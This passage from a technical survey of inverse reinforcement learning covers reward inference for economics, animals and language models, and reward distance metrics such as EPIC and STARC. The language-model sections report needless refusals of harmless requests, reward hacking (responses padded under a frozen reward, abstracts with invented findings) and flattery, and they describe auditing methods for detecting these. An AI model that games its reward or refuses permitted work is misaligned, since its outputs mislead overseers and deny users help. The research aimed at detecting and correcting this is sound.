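Point estimates like these come without a measure of uncertainty. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, derive confidence intervals without assuming a formula for the reward or the dynamics. They start from the look-alike reward, log π(a | s), which differs from the true reward only by shaping and therefore gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the original environment.

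In the two-room example, starting from A, always heading for B is worth −3.41 under the look-alike reward, and the agent's own behaviour is worth −6.01. The difference of 2.60 matches the true difference (9 − 6.40), and the observer can find it without an anchor. However, this difference leaves out private shocks, which could reverse the comparison, as they did for the helper who took over the buttons.

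Recovering the reward itself requires a normalisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the average reward under some reference policy in every state. If the reference policy always takes the same action, that action is called an anchor. In the formula for rewards that fit, v(s) is then the value of following the reference policy when the reward at each step is the known average reward minus log π(a | s). If "stay" is the anchor and its known reward in A is 0, each step there contributes −log 0.289 = 1.24, so v(A) is ten times that, or 12.41. Estimating π is a classification problem, and estimating v is a series of regressions.

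The factor of ten also multiplies errors. Suppose the observer estimates the probability of staying in A as 0.25 instead of 0.289 and gets everything else right. With 135 presses in A, an error at least this large occurs about one time in three. This error lowers the recovered reward for switching out of B from its true value of 1 to −0.31, but lowers the estimated gain from always heading for B only from 2.60 to 2.52. Observers who only need to compare policies should probably avoid estimating the reward.

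Machine-learning estimates cause a further problem, because flexible methods usually reduce variance by introducing some bias. Suppose a smoothed classifier, fitted to 10,000 presses, estimates the probability of heading for B as 0.69 when the true value and the observed frequency are both 0.711. The implied log-odds are 0.80, and a 95% interval that allows only for sampling error runs from 0.76 to 0.84, which excludes the true value of 0.9. To correct the estimate, the observer can divide the average gap between the observed and predicted frequencies, 0.021, by 0.69 × 0.31 and add the result, 0.098, to the log-odds. The corrected estimate is 0.898, and an interval of the same width around it contains the true value.

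Van der Laan and colleagues derive the equivalent corrections for rewards and policy values. One part of the correction uses the differences between recorded actions and their predicted probabilities. The second part uses the differences between the values of recorded next states and their predicted values, as in existing methods for evaluating policies from logs that include rewards. This second part gives more weight to records of actions that the new policy takes more often than the demonstrator did. If the new policy depends on rare actions, a few records dominate and the interval becomes appropriately wide.

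The intervals are valid for large samples if the machine-learning errors shrink fast enough and every action has at least some minimum probability in every state. For example, a doctor who never operates violates the second condition. The method also takes the discount factor, the softmax model and the normalisation as given, so the intervals don't account for mistakes in any of them.

### Readers who can leave

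After each episode, readers of serial fiction decide whether to continue or stop, and continuing often means either paying now or waiting for free access. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, studied these choices using 15 months of reading and payment records from one platform. The state includes the text of the chapters, and readers' expectations about the next chapter would be hard to specify, so the study adapts adversarial IRL to learn from the recorded transitions.

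AIRL's original guarantee covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, whereas a reader's reward depends on whether they pay, wait or leave. Lee and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by treating leaving as an anchor action that is worth 0 and leads to a permanent end state also worth 0. The value of remaining a reader is then −log π(leave | s), which is 3.91 if 2% of readers leave at a given point in a story and 2.30 if 10% leave. Leaving ends the process, so an error in its probability does not accumulate over future steps, as it does for "stay" in the two rooms.

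The method also divides readers into groups with different rewards, alternating between estimating each reader's group and learning the groups' rewards. Two groups, "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read", account for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. In simulations with the recovered rewards, free access helps readers with a high willingness to pay get through weaker episodes, which can increase their later purchases. Rawat and Rust report that the study recommends charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free.

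These predictions depend on the assumption that leaving is worth the same to every reader at every point in a story. It may not be, since someone who stops at a cliffhanger may keep wondering how the story ends, while someone who stops late at night may need sleep. As with other anchors, the choice data can't reveal an error in this assumption. If the observer knows how much readers mind paying, an error would matter less for predictions about price changes than for predictions about changes to waiting times.

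A simulation described in econirl's *AIRL-Het*, the documentation for a software version of the method, gives similar reason for caution. The test used two groups of artificial readers and 61 states. The software put 89.5% of reading histories in the right group. The largest loss from acting on the recovered reward was 0.015 after a change to the rewards and 0.119 after a change to the transitions. The software does not provide standard errors.

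Real changes in policy offer a better check. In *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, Lee, Kumar and Sudhir used a natural experiment in which a US fiction platform cut waiting times by different amounts across 10,000 series with over a million users. Shorter waits substantially increased reading. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic ones could replace purchases with free reading, except in series with strong cliffhangers, where readers still paid.

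### Animals whose goals change

The methods above assume that each demonstrator has one fixed reward, which poorly describes an animal that gets thirsty, drinks and then explores. Suppose the agent in the two rooms prefers B for the first half of a recording and A, equally strongly, for the second half. It heads for B with probability 0.711 in the first half and 0.289 in the second. An observer who pools the data estimates 0.5 and concludes that the agent has no preference.

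*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) allows the reward to change over time. It describes the reward as a weighted combination of several maps, each of which assigns a value to every location, and the weights drift gradually during the recording. Ashwood and colleagues applied this method to two groups of mice, one short of water, exploring a branching maze of 127 locations, and recovered interpretable maps for both.

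The method has to assume that the reward drifts gradually, because a reward that could change freely at every step could explain any sequence of moves. This assumption also blurs sudden changes. If a mouse loses interest in water as soon as it drinks, a slowly changing weight will spread that change over the surrounding minutes. An observer could instead include thirst in the state and keep the reward fixed, but thirst doesn't appear in a record of the mouse's positions.

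## Inferring rewards for and from language models

IRL can help train a language model by inferring a reward from answers people have written. It can also treat a trained model as the demonstrator and infer the reward that would explain its answers.

### Text as a decision problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The language model is the policy. Rewards are usually not discounted, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the common case in which the whole reward arrives with the token that ends the response.

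Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process that lacks only its reward. Text generation avoids several difficulties of robotics. The dynamics are known exactly, and a computer can restart from any half-finished sentence. Each action has only one possible next state, so reward cannot be redistributed over next states.

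The number of states is still a problem. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token responses. The dynamics are also known only while the model writes alone, because user replies and program outputs come from outside the model.

The reward remains partly ambiguous too. Developers usually train a model to maximise reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, often the same model before this stage of training. The best policy then gives response y to prompt x with probability

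π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For each token, Rafailov and colleagues show that

β log[π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The left side is the look-alike reward, now measured relative to the reference model. It differs from the true reward only by potential shaping. When we sum over a whole response, all the values cancel except the prompt's. Behaviour therefore determines the total reward of each response up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, but not how that total is divided among the tokens.

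Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the trained model answers "yes" 80% of the time. If β is 1, the reward for "yes" is higher than the reward for "no" by log 4, or about 1.39. Rewards of 1.39 for "yes" and 0 for "no" fit these answers exactly as well as rewards of 0 for "yes" and −1.39 for "no".

### From written answers to a reward

The usual way to learn from written answers is supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning that raises the probability of the demonstrated text. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show that reward learning can maximise the same likelihood while also requiring the model to be the best policy for some reward. Like guided cost learning, their algorithm alternates between reward and policy updates. The reward update scores demonstrations above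 the model's current responses, and the policy update increases the model's reward while keeping it close to the reference model.

If any reward is allowed, the added requirement excludes no model, because every model is optimal for its own log-ratio. Any advantage over imitation must then come from restricting the reward, from what the reward network has already learned about text, or from training the model on its own responses. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) uses the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model to the pretrained one as its reward. Maximising that reward with a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the pretrained model would reproduce the fine-tuned model. A smaller weight would exaggerate the changes from fine-tuning.

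Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally uses comparisons instead. People choose between two responses, and researchers fit a reward model by assuming that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(R(y₂) − R(y₁))). Zeng and colleagues point out that this is the same softmax choice, but between two options. Suppose there are three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1, someone writing an answer would produce the best one with probability 0.665, while someone choosing between the best two would pick it with probability 0.731.

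Treating a demonstration as a choice among all possible texts is implausible when the demonstrator is a person, because a writer has not considered them all. Zeng and colleagues count this as a limitation of the model. The reward update also treats the language model's response as worse than the demonstration, even when the response is better. Comparisons avoid both problems, since the annotator has read both responses and can prefer either one, and they are typically cheaper to collect.

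### A judge trained on reference answers

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. The method trains a second language model, the judge, to estimate the probability that an answer came from a reference set rather than from the model being trained. This probability is the model's only reward for a correctly formatted answer. The two models train together, as in GAIL. The model reasons before it answers, but the judge sees only the answer, so the method needs no examples of reasoning.

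Bou and colleagues first tested their method on tasks with checkable answers. They did not use the checks in the method itself, only to measure success. The table gives judge sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Imitation | Trained on the true check | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% (0.6) | 94.9% (4) |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% (1.7) | 87.8% (32) |
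| Chemical formulas from molecular structure | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% (8) | 81.6% (32) |

The larger judges beat the true check in the first two rows, but by less than the margin of error, and the learned rewards had more training steps. Imitation did best on the third task. Even so, a reward learned without correctness labels matched an exact check on two tasks where imitation did badly.

In the main experiment, which had no check on correctness, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from their titles alone, and a 235-billion-parameter judge compared them with the real abstracts. Evaluators then saw one real and one generated abstract and tried to pick out the generated one. Biomedical scientists chose wrongly 55% of the time for the trained model, 44% for the same model before training, 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 27% for Claude Opus 5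 and 21% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the gain from training could be due to chance. A panel of five language models gave clearer evidence, choosing wrongly 35% of the time for the trained model and at most 4% for the untrained model, the other companies' models and a model trained by imitation.

These figures measure how closely the abstracts resemble real ones, not the merit of the proposals. The later abstracts cite preliminary findings, which the model must have invented, since it received only a title. This makes them look more real, because real applicants report findings. Bou and colleagues suggest giving actual results to both the model and the judge.

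Other work has had less success in learning correctness from examples. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human-written bug fixes. When the only reward came from a discriminator, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its fixes were not correct more often. When Damani and colleagues multiplied the discriminator's output by the unit test result, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. The judge's size may explain part of the difference, as small judges also did worse in Bou and colleagues' tests. Short answers, such as numbers, also give a judge few differences in style to rely on.

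### Rewards that stop working under pressure

A learned reward is accurate, at best, for the kinds of text used to fit it, but training with it pushes the model towards other kinds. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) made this easy to observe by building a reward from eight features of a response, including its helpfulness, harmlessness, topics and length. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters using 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for either adults or children. Another language model then compared the trained model's responses with those of the original model.

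Supervised fine-tuning alone won 79.0% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Adding direct preference optimisation, which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, raised the win rate to 82.0%. Adding the learned reward instead of direct preference optimisation raised it to 85.8%, provided the reward was regularly refitted to the model's latest responses.

With a frozen reward, the win rate was only 58.1%. The reward increased with length, and the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the frozen reward ranked the model's response above a demonstration about 92% of the time. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, freezing hardly mattered, and the win rate was 83.7% with a frozen reward and 84.6% with a refitted one. The fault was easy to find and correct because the features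 were named, but it could be much harder to find in a large network.

Bou and colleagues saw a similar failure with a frozen judge that followed written instructions instead of learning from examples. The reward it gave kept rising while 125 of 128 generated abstracts converged on microplastics and Pacific oysters. Refitting the reward during training prevents much of this, but, as with the almond-pouring robot, it mainly produces a good model, not a reward that others can reuse.

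### Reconstructing the reward behind a model

Researchers can test reconstruction by training a model on a known reward and trying to recover it from the model's outputs. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) did this with a reward for avoiding toxic language. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, extended the idea to finding reward hacking, which means raising the reward through some flaw in it without doing the task better. Their method needs only samples from the trained model and from a baseline, the model before RLHF:

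1. **Collect responses.** For each prompt, sample one response from the trained model and four from the baseline.
2. **Fit a reward.** Train a separate network to pick out the trained model's response by giving it the highest score.
3. **Split the reward into features.** Train a sparse autoencoder, which describes the reward network's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward.
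4. **Find suspicious features.** Take a few hundred responses already labelled as hacking, and flag features that add unusually much to their reward.
5. **Repair the model.** Train it again with the flagged features removed from the reward or penalised.

The second step avoids computing Z(x), which would require a sum over all possible responses. If response i came from the trained model and the others from the baseline, the probability of the whole set is the product of all the baseline probabilities times exp(R(x, y_i))/Z(x), with β set to 1. Only exp(R(x, y_i)) depends on i, so everything else cancels:

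P(i came from the trained model) = exp(R(x, y_i)) / Σ_j exp(R(x, y_j)).

In the earlier example, if one candidate is "yes" and the other is "no", the "yes" came from the trained model with probability 0.8. The network must therefore score "yes" 1.39 higher than "no", which is the correct difference.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although they claim in the introduction that it was always at least 0.89. When two responses were compared, both rewards gave the same one the higher score 84 to 88% of the time.

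Beigi and colleagues warn that a high correlation does not guarantee the same behaviour in training, because the rewards may differ where they most influence the model. So they trained a new copy of the baseline on each reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses to the original trained model's in 46 to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. In a comparison of methods, the new model achieved 94% of the original's gain in true reward, but its KL divergence from the original was still about half the baseline's. Direct preference optimisation on the two models' outputs copied the original slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6% against 48.1%, so reconstructing the reward is unnecessary if the aim is only to copy a model.

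The flagged features were good at detecting known kinds of hacking. A hacked response scored higher on them than a clean one 86 to 91% of the time, compared with 68 to 72% for the reward used in training and 58 to 79% for simple rules such as checking length. In a model that had become too cautious, penalising the features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, without reducing refusals of harmful ones.

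### What a reconstructed reward shows

A reconstructed reward estimates how much more likely the trained model is than the baseline to give each response. Rafailov and colleagues' result implies that every language model has some reward that fits it, so finding one is not evidence that the model has a goal. If a developer fine-tuned a model to imitate Victorian letters without using a reward, the contrastive method would still return one that favours Victorian phrasing. The features in *IR³* belong to the separate reward network, so they need not correspond to anything inside the model under study.

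The reconstructed reward also depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline and the trained model flatter users equally often, the reconstructed reward includes no bonus for flattery, however common it is.

Such a reward can still help an auditor. It condenses thousands of responses into a scoring rule, can be fitted without access to the model's weights or training records, and may reveal that training encouraged padding or needless refusals. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian IRL to identify unfamiliar prompts on which the inferred objective can't be trusted. An auditor is then less likely to overinterpret one reward that happens to fit.

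The main objection is that *IR³* requires labelled examples of hacking, while an audit most needs to find problems nobody has anticipated. Its detection scores therefore show that it can recognise more cases of a known fault. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 50,000 prompts has only a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a single example would barely change the fitted reward. The tests also used models trained on one known reward. Commercial models usually go through several training stages with different objectives, so there may be no single reward to recover.

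An unexpected feature in a reconstructed reward is therefore worth investigating, and the auditor can do so by giving the model new prompts designed to elicit the behaviour the feature would reward. Finding no such features is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

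## Testing a recovered reward and judging how much data is enough

Researchers usually test a recovered reward in one of four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest. They use it to predict choices left out of the fitting, train a new agent on it, train a new agent on it in a changed environment, or compare it with the true reward in a simulation.

### Four tests

Testing a method on held-out choices shows whether it has learned a general pattern or only memorised its data. One common score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the demonstrator's actual choice. In the two rooms, a coin toss scores 0.693 and the true reward scores 0.601. No model can score below 0.601 on average, because the demonstrator's choices are partly random. But the look-alike reward, which only copies button presses, also scores 0.601. So although a poor score is informative, a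 perfect one gives little evidence about which of the fitting rewards the method has found.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call training a new agent the rollout method. The look-alike passes this test too, since an agent that maximises it always heads for B and earns the full 9. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A is blocked, it goes to C, the worst state. The rollout method can also fail a good reward if the training algorithm doesn't optimise it well enough.

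Adversarial methods train a policy alongside the reward. Scoring that policy avoids further training but can make the reward look better than it is. In Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment, where higher scores are better, the policy trained alongside a state-only AIRL reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained from scratch on the finished AIRL reward scored −27.3. The reward was apparently accurate only along the paths that the original policy took.

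Changing the dynamics, as in the test with the disabled ant, exposes rewards that encode habits, such as the look-alike, but the test covers only the changes that are tried. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid that lead to the same route on a dry floor. On a slippery floor, one of them makes it worth accepting a penalty of 1 to keep away from a drop with a penalty of 4. Moving the goal might never reveal that difference.

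In a simulation, the researcher writes the true reward and can compare it directly with the recovered one, which can reveal errors that no trained agent encountered. But the simulated demonstrator usually follows the assumed behaviour model exactly, so success shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, and human demonstrators may not satisfy those assumptions.

For real data, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in for the true reward to a much larger dataset. They also suggest grouping the rewards that different methods recover, on the grounds that a large group is more likely to be right. Agreement seems to be weak evidence when the methods share a behaviour model. In the two-room example, two quite different algorithms described earlier both recover the same wrong weight for being in B, about 0.45.

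### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how much a recovered reward differs from the true one. The true reward of the two rooms, listed by state and action, is (0, 0, 1, 1). Doubling it doesn't change how it ranks policies, but the doubled reward is 1.41 away from the original. Multiplying the true reward by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders but are only 0.03 apart.

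Correlation ignores differences in scale between two rewards, but not differences due to shaping. The true reward and the look-alike have a correlation of exactly zero, even though they rank all policies identically before the buttons swap.

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first distance that deals with both, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It replaces each reward with a standard version,

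C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. If someone adds a potential to R, the terms in the expectation cancel it. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

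EPIC depends heavily on the choice of transitions. For the true reward and the look-alike written on states and actions, it gives 0 over the transitions possible before the swap, 1 over those possible afterwards, and 0.71 over all conceivable ones. The table shows the same sensitivity in the maze experiment. Gleave and colleagues built the "Mirage" reward to make the measure give a misleading result. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

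| Reward | EPIC distance, random movement | EPIC distance, random and expert movement | Score of new agents | Score after the wall moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
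| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Low distances mostly predict good scores, even in the altered maze. But random movement rarely reaches the remote spot, so on that data Mirage has a lower distance than any learned reward. On expert movement alone, its distance is 0.00005. Demonstrations are therefore poor data for testing a reward learned from demonstrations. In the last column, agents trained on the preference-based reward beat those trained on the true one, which shows how noisy the rollout method can be.

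The EPIC distance gives an upper bound on regret, the return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. The regret is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K grows as the chosen transitions cover the relevant behaviour less well. In the two rooms, with all conceivable transitions weighted equally, this bound is more than 900 times the distance. An agent that starts in A can lose at most 9, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.01.

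Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns the agent could get. For example, suppose one reward gives 1 for being in A and another gives 1 for being in B. Half of all days, chosen at random, are sunny, and both rewards add 5 on those days. The two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders, but the shared bonus makes them highly correlated, so their EPIC distance is only 0.20.

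*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike any in their training data, where the rewards are unreliable. The paper proposes a distance, DARD, that uses the transition dynamics to stay closer to possible transitions. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards for impossible transitions can still affect DARD.

### STARC metrics

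Skalse and colleagues' alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics. They use the environment's dynamics to remove every difference that cannot affect the ranking of policies. One version works as follows:

1. **Remove shaping and redistribution.** Fix any policy π, such as random action, and compute its value function V^π under the reward. Replace the reward with c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s), averaging over the next states that the dynamics allow. This is the advantage of action a over following π.
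2. **Rescale.** Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. **Measure.** Take the Euclidean distance between the two results and halve it, so that it lies between 0 and 1.

In the two rooms, random pressing is worth 4.5 from A and 5.5 from B under the true reward. Heading for B therefore has an advantage of 0.45 in either room, and heading for A has −0.45. Under the look-alike, random pressing is worth 4.5 from both rooms, but the advantages are the same, so the distance between the two rewards is zero. After the swap, the buttons that lead to B still have positive advantages under the true reward, but under the look-alike the buttons that now lead to A do. Every advantage has opposite signs under the two rewards, so the distance is 1.

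The mixed reward with a weight of 0.45 also goes from 0 to 1. It favours A only slightly after the swap, but rescaling makes a slight preference count as much as a strong one.

A STARC distance of zero means that two rewards rank all policies identically, and zero is the only value for which this holds. For other values, there are two bounds. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the true and recovered rewards, and let d be the distance. If an agent moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that the recovered reward rates at least as highly, then

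J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d.

There is always such a pair of policies with a loss of at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d. The positive constants U and L depend on the environment and the version of the metric, but not on the rewards. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The upper bound covers half-trained agents as well as optimal ones. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and a distance of 0.1 can't be converted into a percentage loss without working out the constants.

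*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts the score for unrelated rewards near 0.5, rather than 1, and reports that almost all pairs of rewards fall there. With the halved Euclidean distance, though, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2/2, or about 0.71, apart. Either way, a middling score probably means the method has learned nothing useful.

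Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC metric. In Reacher, a continuous task with a simulated arm, they had to estimate the distances from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward should have scored 0 but scored 0.90, while a random reward scored 1.38 and the exact opposite scored 1.71. The ranking is right, but the values are far off because sampling noise always adds to a distance. Anyone who uses such estimates should include a shaped copy of the true reward to see what score a perfect match gets.

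STARC metrics also require value functions, which take a lot of computation in large environments. EPIC doesn't need them, but it does need broad data, a problem that Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) address in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. On a 10 × 10 grid, EPIC's formula can require the reward for moving between any two of the 100 squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. Their EPIC-based distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the standard version so that missing transitions distort it less. In their tests, SRRD was better than earlier distances at identifying which recovered rewards came from the same agent.

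A STARC distance depends on the dynamics, so it should be computed for the environment where the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate use STARC distances in their theorems on transfer.

### How many samples the feasible set requires

These distances measure how wrong a reward is, but not how much data it would take to improve it. Theorists study the amount of data required as sample complexity, the number of observations needed to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. Most of this work focuses on estimating the whole feasible reward set.

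In the standard setting, a task has S states, A actions and H steps. The observer can pick any state and action and see a random next state, or pick any state and see what the expert does there. The error is the Hausdorff distance between the true set of rewards and the estimated set, which is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) notes that the Hausdorff distance depends on how one measures the distance between individual rewards. The theorems generally use plain numerical differences, not STARC.

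Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the worst case, an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ takes a number of samples of the order of

(H³SA/ε²) × (S + log(1/δ)).

The US-IRL algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so it can't be improved much. In a large problem, doubling the number of states quadruples the number of samples needed, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight.

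The second factor of S arises because the estimate must work for every reward in the set, including the one most affected by errors in the estimated dynamics. Suppose an action leads to 100 equally likely states and the observer samples it 10,000 times. For one fixed value function between 0 and 1, the estimated average next value is typically off by at most 0.005. For a value function that gives 1 to the states that appear more often in the sample than expected and 0 to the rest, it is off by about 0.04.

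Even an exact feasible set can contain very different rewards, as it did for the optimal agent in the two rooms. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that no algorithm can guarantee finding a single reward that gives every policy close to its true return, even when the algorithm has the exact dynamics and expert policy. If a policy visits only states the expert avoids, its true return could be zero or the maximum, and the demonstrations are consistent with both.

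They also show that the feasible set is impractical to estimate when there are very many states, even if a few known features describe the rewards and dynamics. In their example, a task lasts one step, and one action earns θ in every state while the other earns 0. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the other action in just one state, θ must be 0. An observer must therefore see what the expert does in every state, which takes a million observations if there are a million states.

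### Reward compatibility

That example is difficult only because the feasible set has no room for near misses. If θ is 1 and a million states are equally likely, an expert who errs in one of them loses a millionth of a point on average, yet the set excludes that reward altogether. Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under a proposed reward:

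shortfall(r) = J⋆(r) − J^E(r).

Here J⋆(r) is the best possible expected return under r, and J^E(r) is the expert's. They call the difference, or shortfall, "(non)compatibility", because a larger value means a worse fit. Suppose someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. Two candidate rewards both assign 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup, but the first assigns 0.99 to the muffin and the second assigns it 0. The shortfall is 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second. Neither reward is feasible, but the second is a much worse account of the choice.

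Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, tests whether a proposed reward's shortfall is below a threshold. It first explores the environment without a reward. It then averages the proposed reward over the demonstrations to estimate J^E, plans with the exploration data to estimate J⋆, and subtracts the first estimate from the second. The table shows how many trajectories are enough to estimate the shortfall to within ε, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors.

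| Problem | Expert trajectories | Exploration trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, any reward | (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ) | (H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)) |
| Finite, short list of N rewards | (H²/ε²) log(N/δ) | (H³SA/ε²) N log(N/δ) |
| Rewards and dynamics linear in d known features | (H³d/ε²) log(1/δ) | (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) |

In a finite problem, preparing for any possible reward takes at least as much data as estimating the feasible set. A short list of candidate rewards or a few good features reduces the data needed, and in both cases the number of demonstrations no longer depends on the number of states. With ten steps and ten candidate rewards between 0 and 1, about 1,340 demonstrations are enough for ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. Exploration still takes more data as states are added, unless features describe the dynamics.

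Low shortfall is a weak requirement. A constant reward has a shortfall of zero, and dividing any reward by 100 divides its shortfall by 100, so candidates need a common scale. If we know that the expert falls short by between L and U, we can instead measure how far a candidate's shortfall is from that range. For example, the two-room agent that heads for B with probability 0.711 falls short by 2.60 under the true reward. An observer who expects a shortfall of 2 to 3 would therefore accept the true reward and reject the constant one.

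Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that a compatible reward may be unsafe to optimise. In the food example, giving a reward of 1 to the soup and 0 to the cake leaves the shortfall at 0.01 but changes the recommendation from cake to soup. They consider a reward safe to optimise if every nearly optimal policy under it visits states and actions about as often as the expert does, but this guarantees good performance only in the original environment.

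With recorded data alone, even the shortfall may be impossible to estimate, since an action missing from the log could lead to any state. For such cases, Lazzati and colleagues compute the smallest and largest shortfalls consistent with the log. They have not yet tested their algorithms in experiments.

### Warning signs

Several of these problems leave recognisable traces, though most have more than one possible cause.

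| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward predicts choices well, but new agents fail when the dynamics change | The reward stores the demonstrator's habits | Collect a few demonstrations under different dynamics; in simulation, compute the STARC distance there |
| The policy trained alongside the reward does well, but agents trained from scratch do badly | The reward is accurate only near that policy's usual paths | Score only new agents, over several runs, and refit the reward to their behaviour |
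| In simulation, agents trained on the true reward also do badly | The training algorithm is at fault | Use exact planning on a smaller version of the task |
| Repeated runs give different rewards but the same behaviour | Many rewards fit the data | Remove shaping and rescale before comparing; if the rewards differ in the new environment, collect different data |
| The distance to the true reward is tiny on demonstrations and large on other data | The test data are too narrow | Mix expert and random behaviour |
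| Almost every policy scores well under the reward | The reward is nearly constant or its scale is too small | Compare the expert's return with the best and worst possible returns |
| The policy ranking keeps changing as demonstrations are added | There are too few demonstrations | Refit on random halves of the data and compare the rankings |
| Prediction errors cluster in particular situations, however much data there is | The behaviour model or the list of features is wrong | Compare the predictions with those of behavioural cloning, situation by situation |

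## When the demonstrator does not act as assumed

Suppose someone can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after two steps. Their discount factor is 0.5 per step, so the later reward is worth only 0.5 to them, and they take the 1. An observer knows that the immediate reward is 1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The observer therefore infers that 0.81 times the later reward is less than 1, which puts the later reward below about 1.23. A planner that uses this estimate and a discount factor of 0.9 will also take the 1. With the true reward, it would have waited, because 2 after two steps has a discounted value of 1.62.

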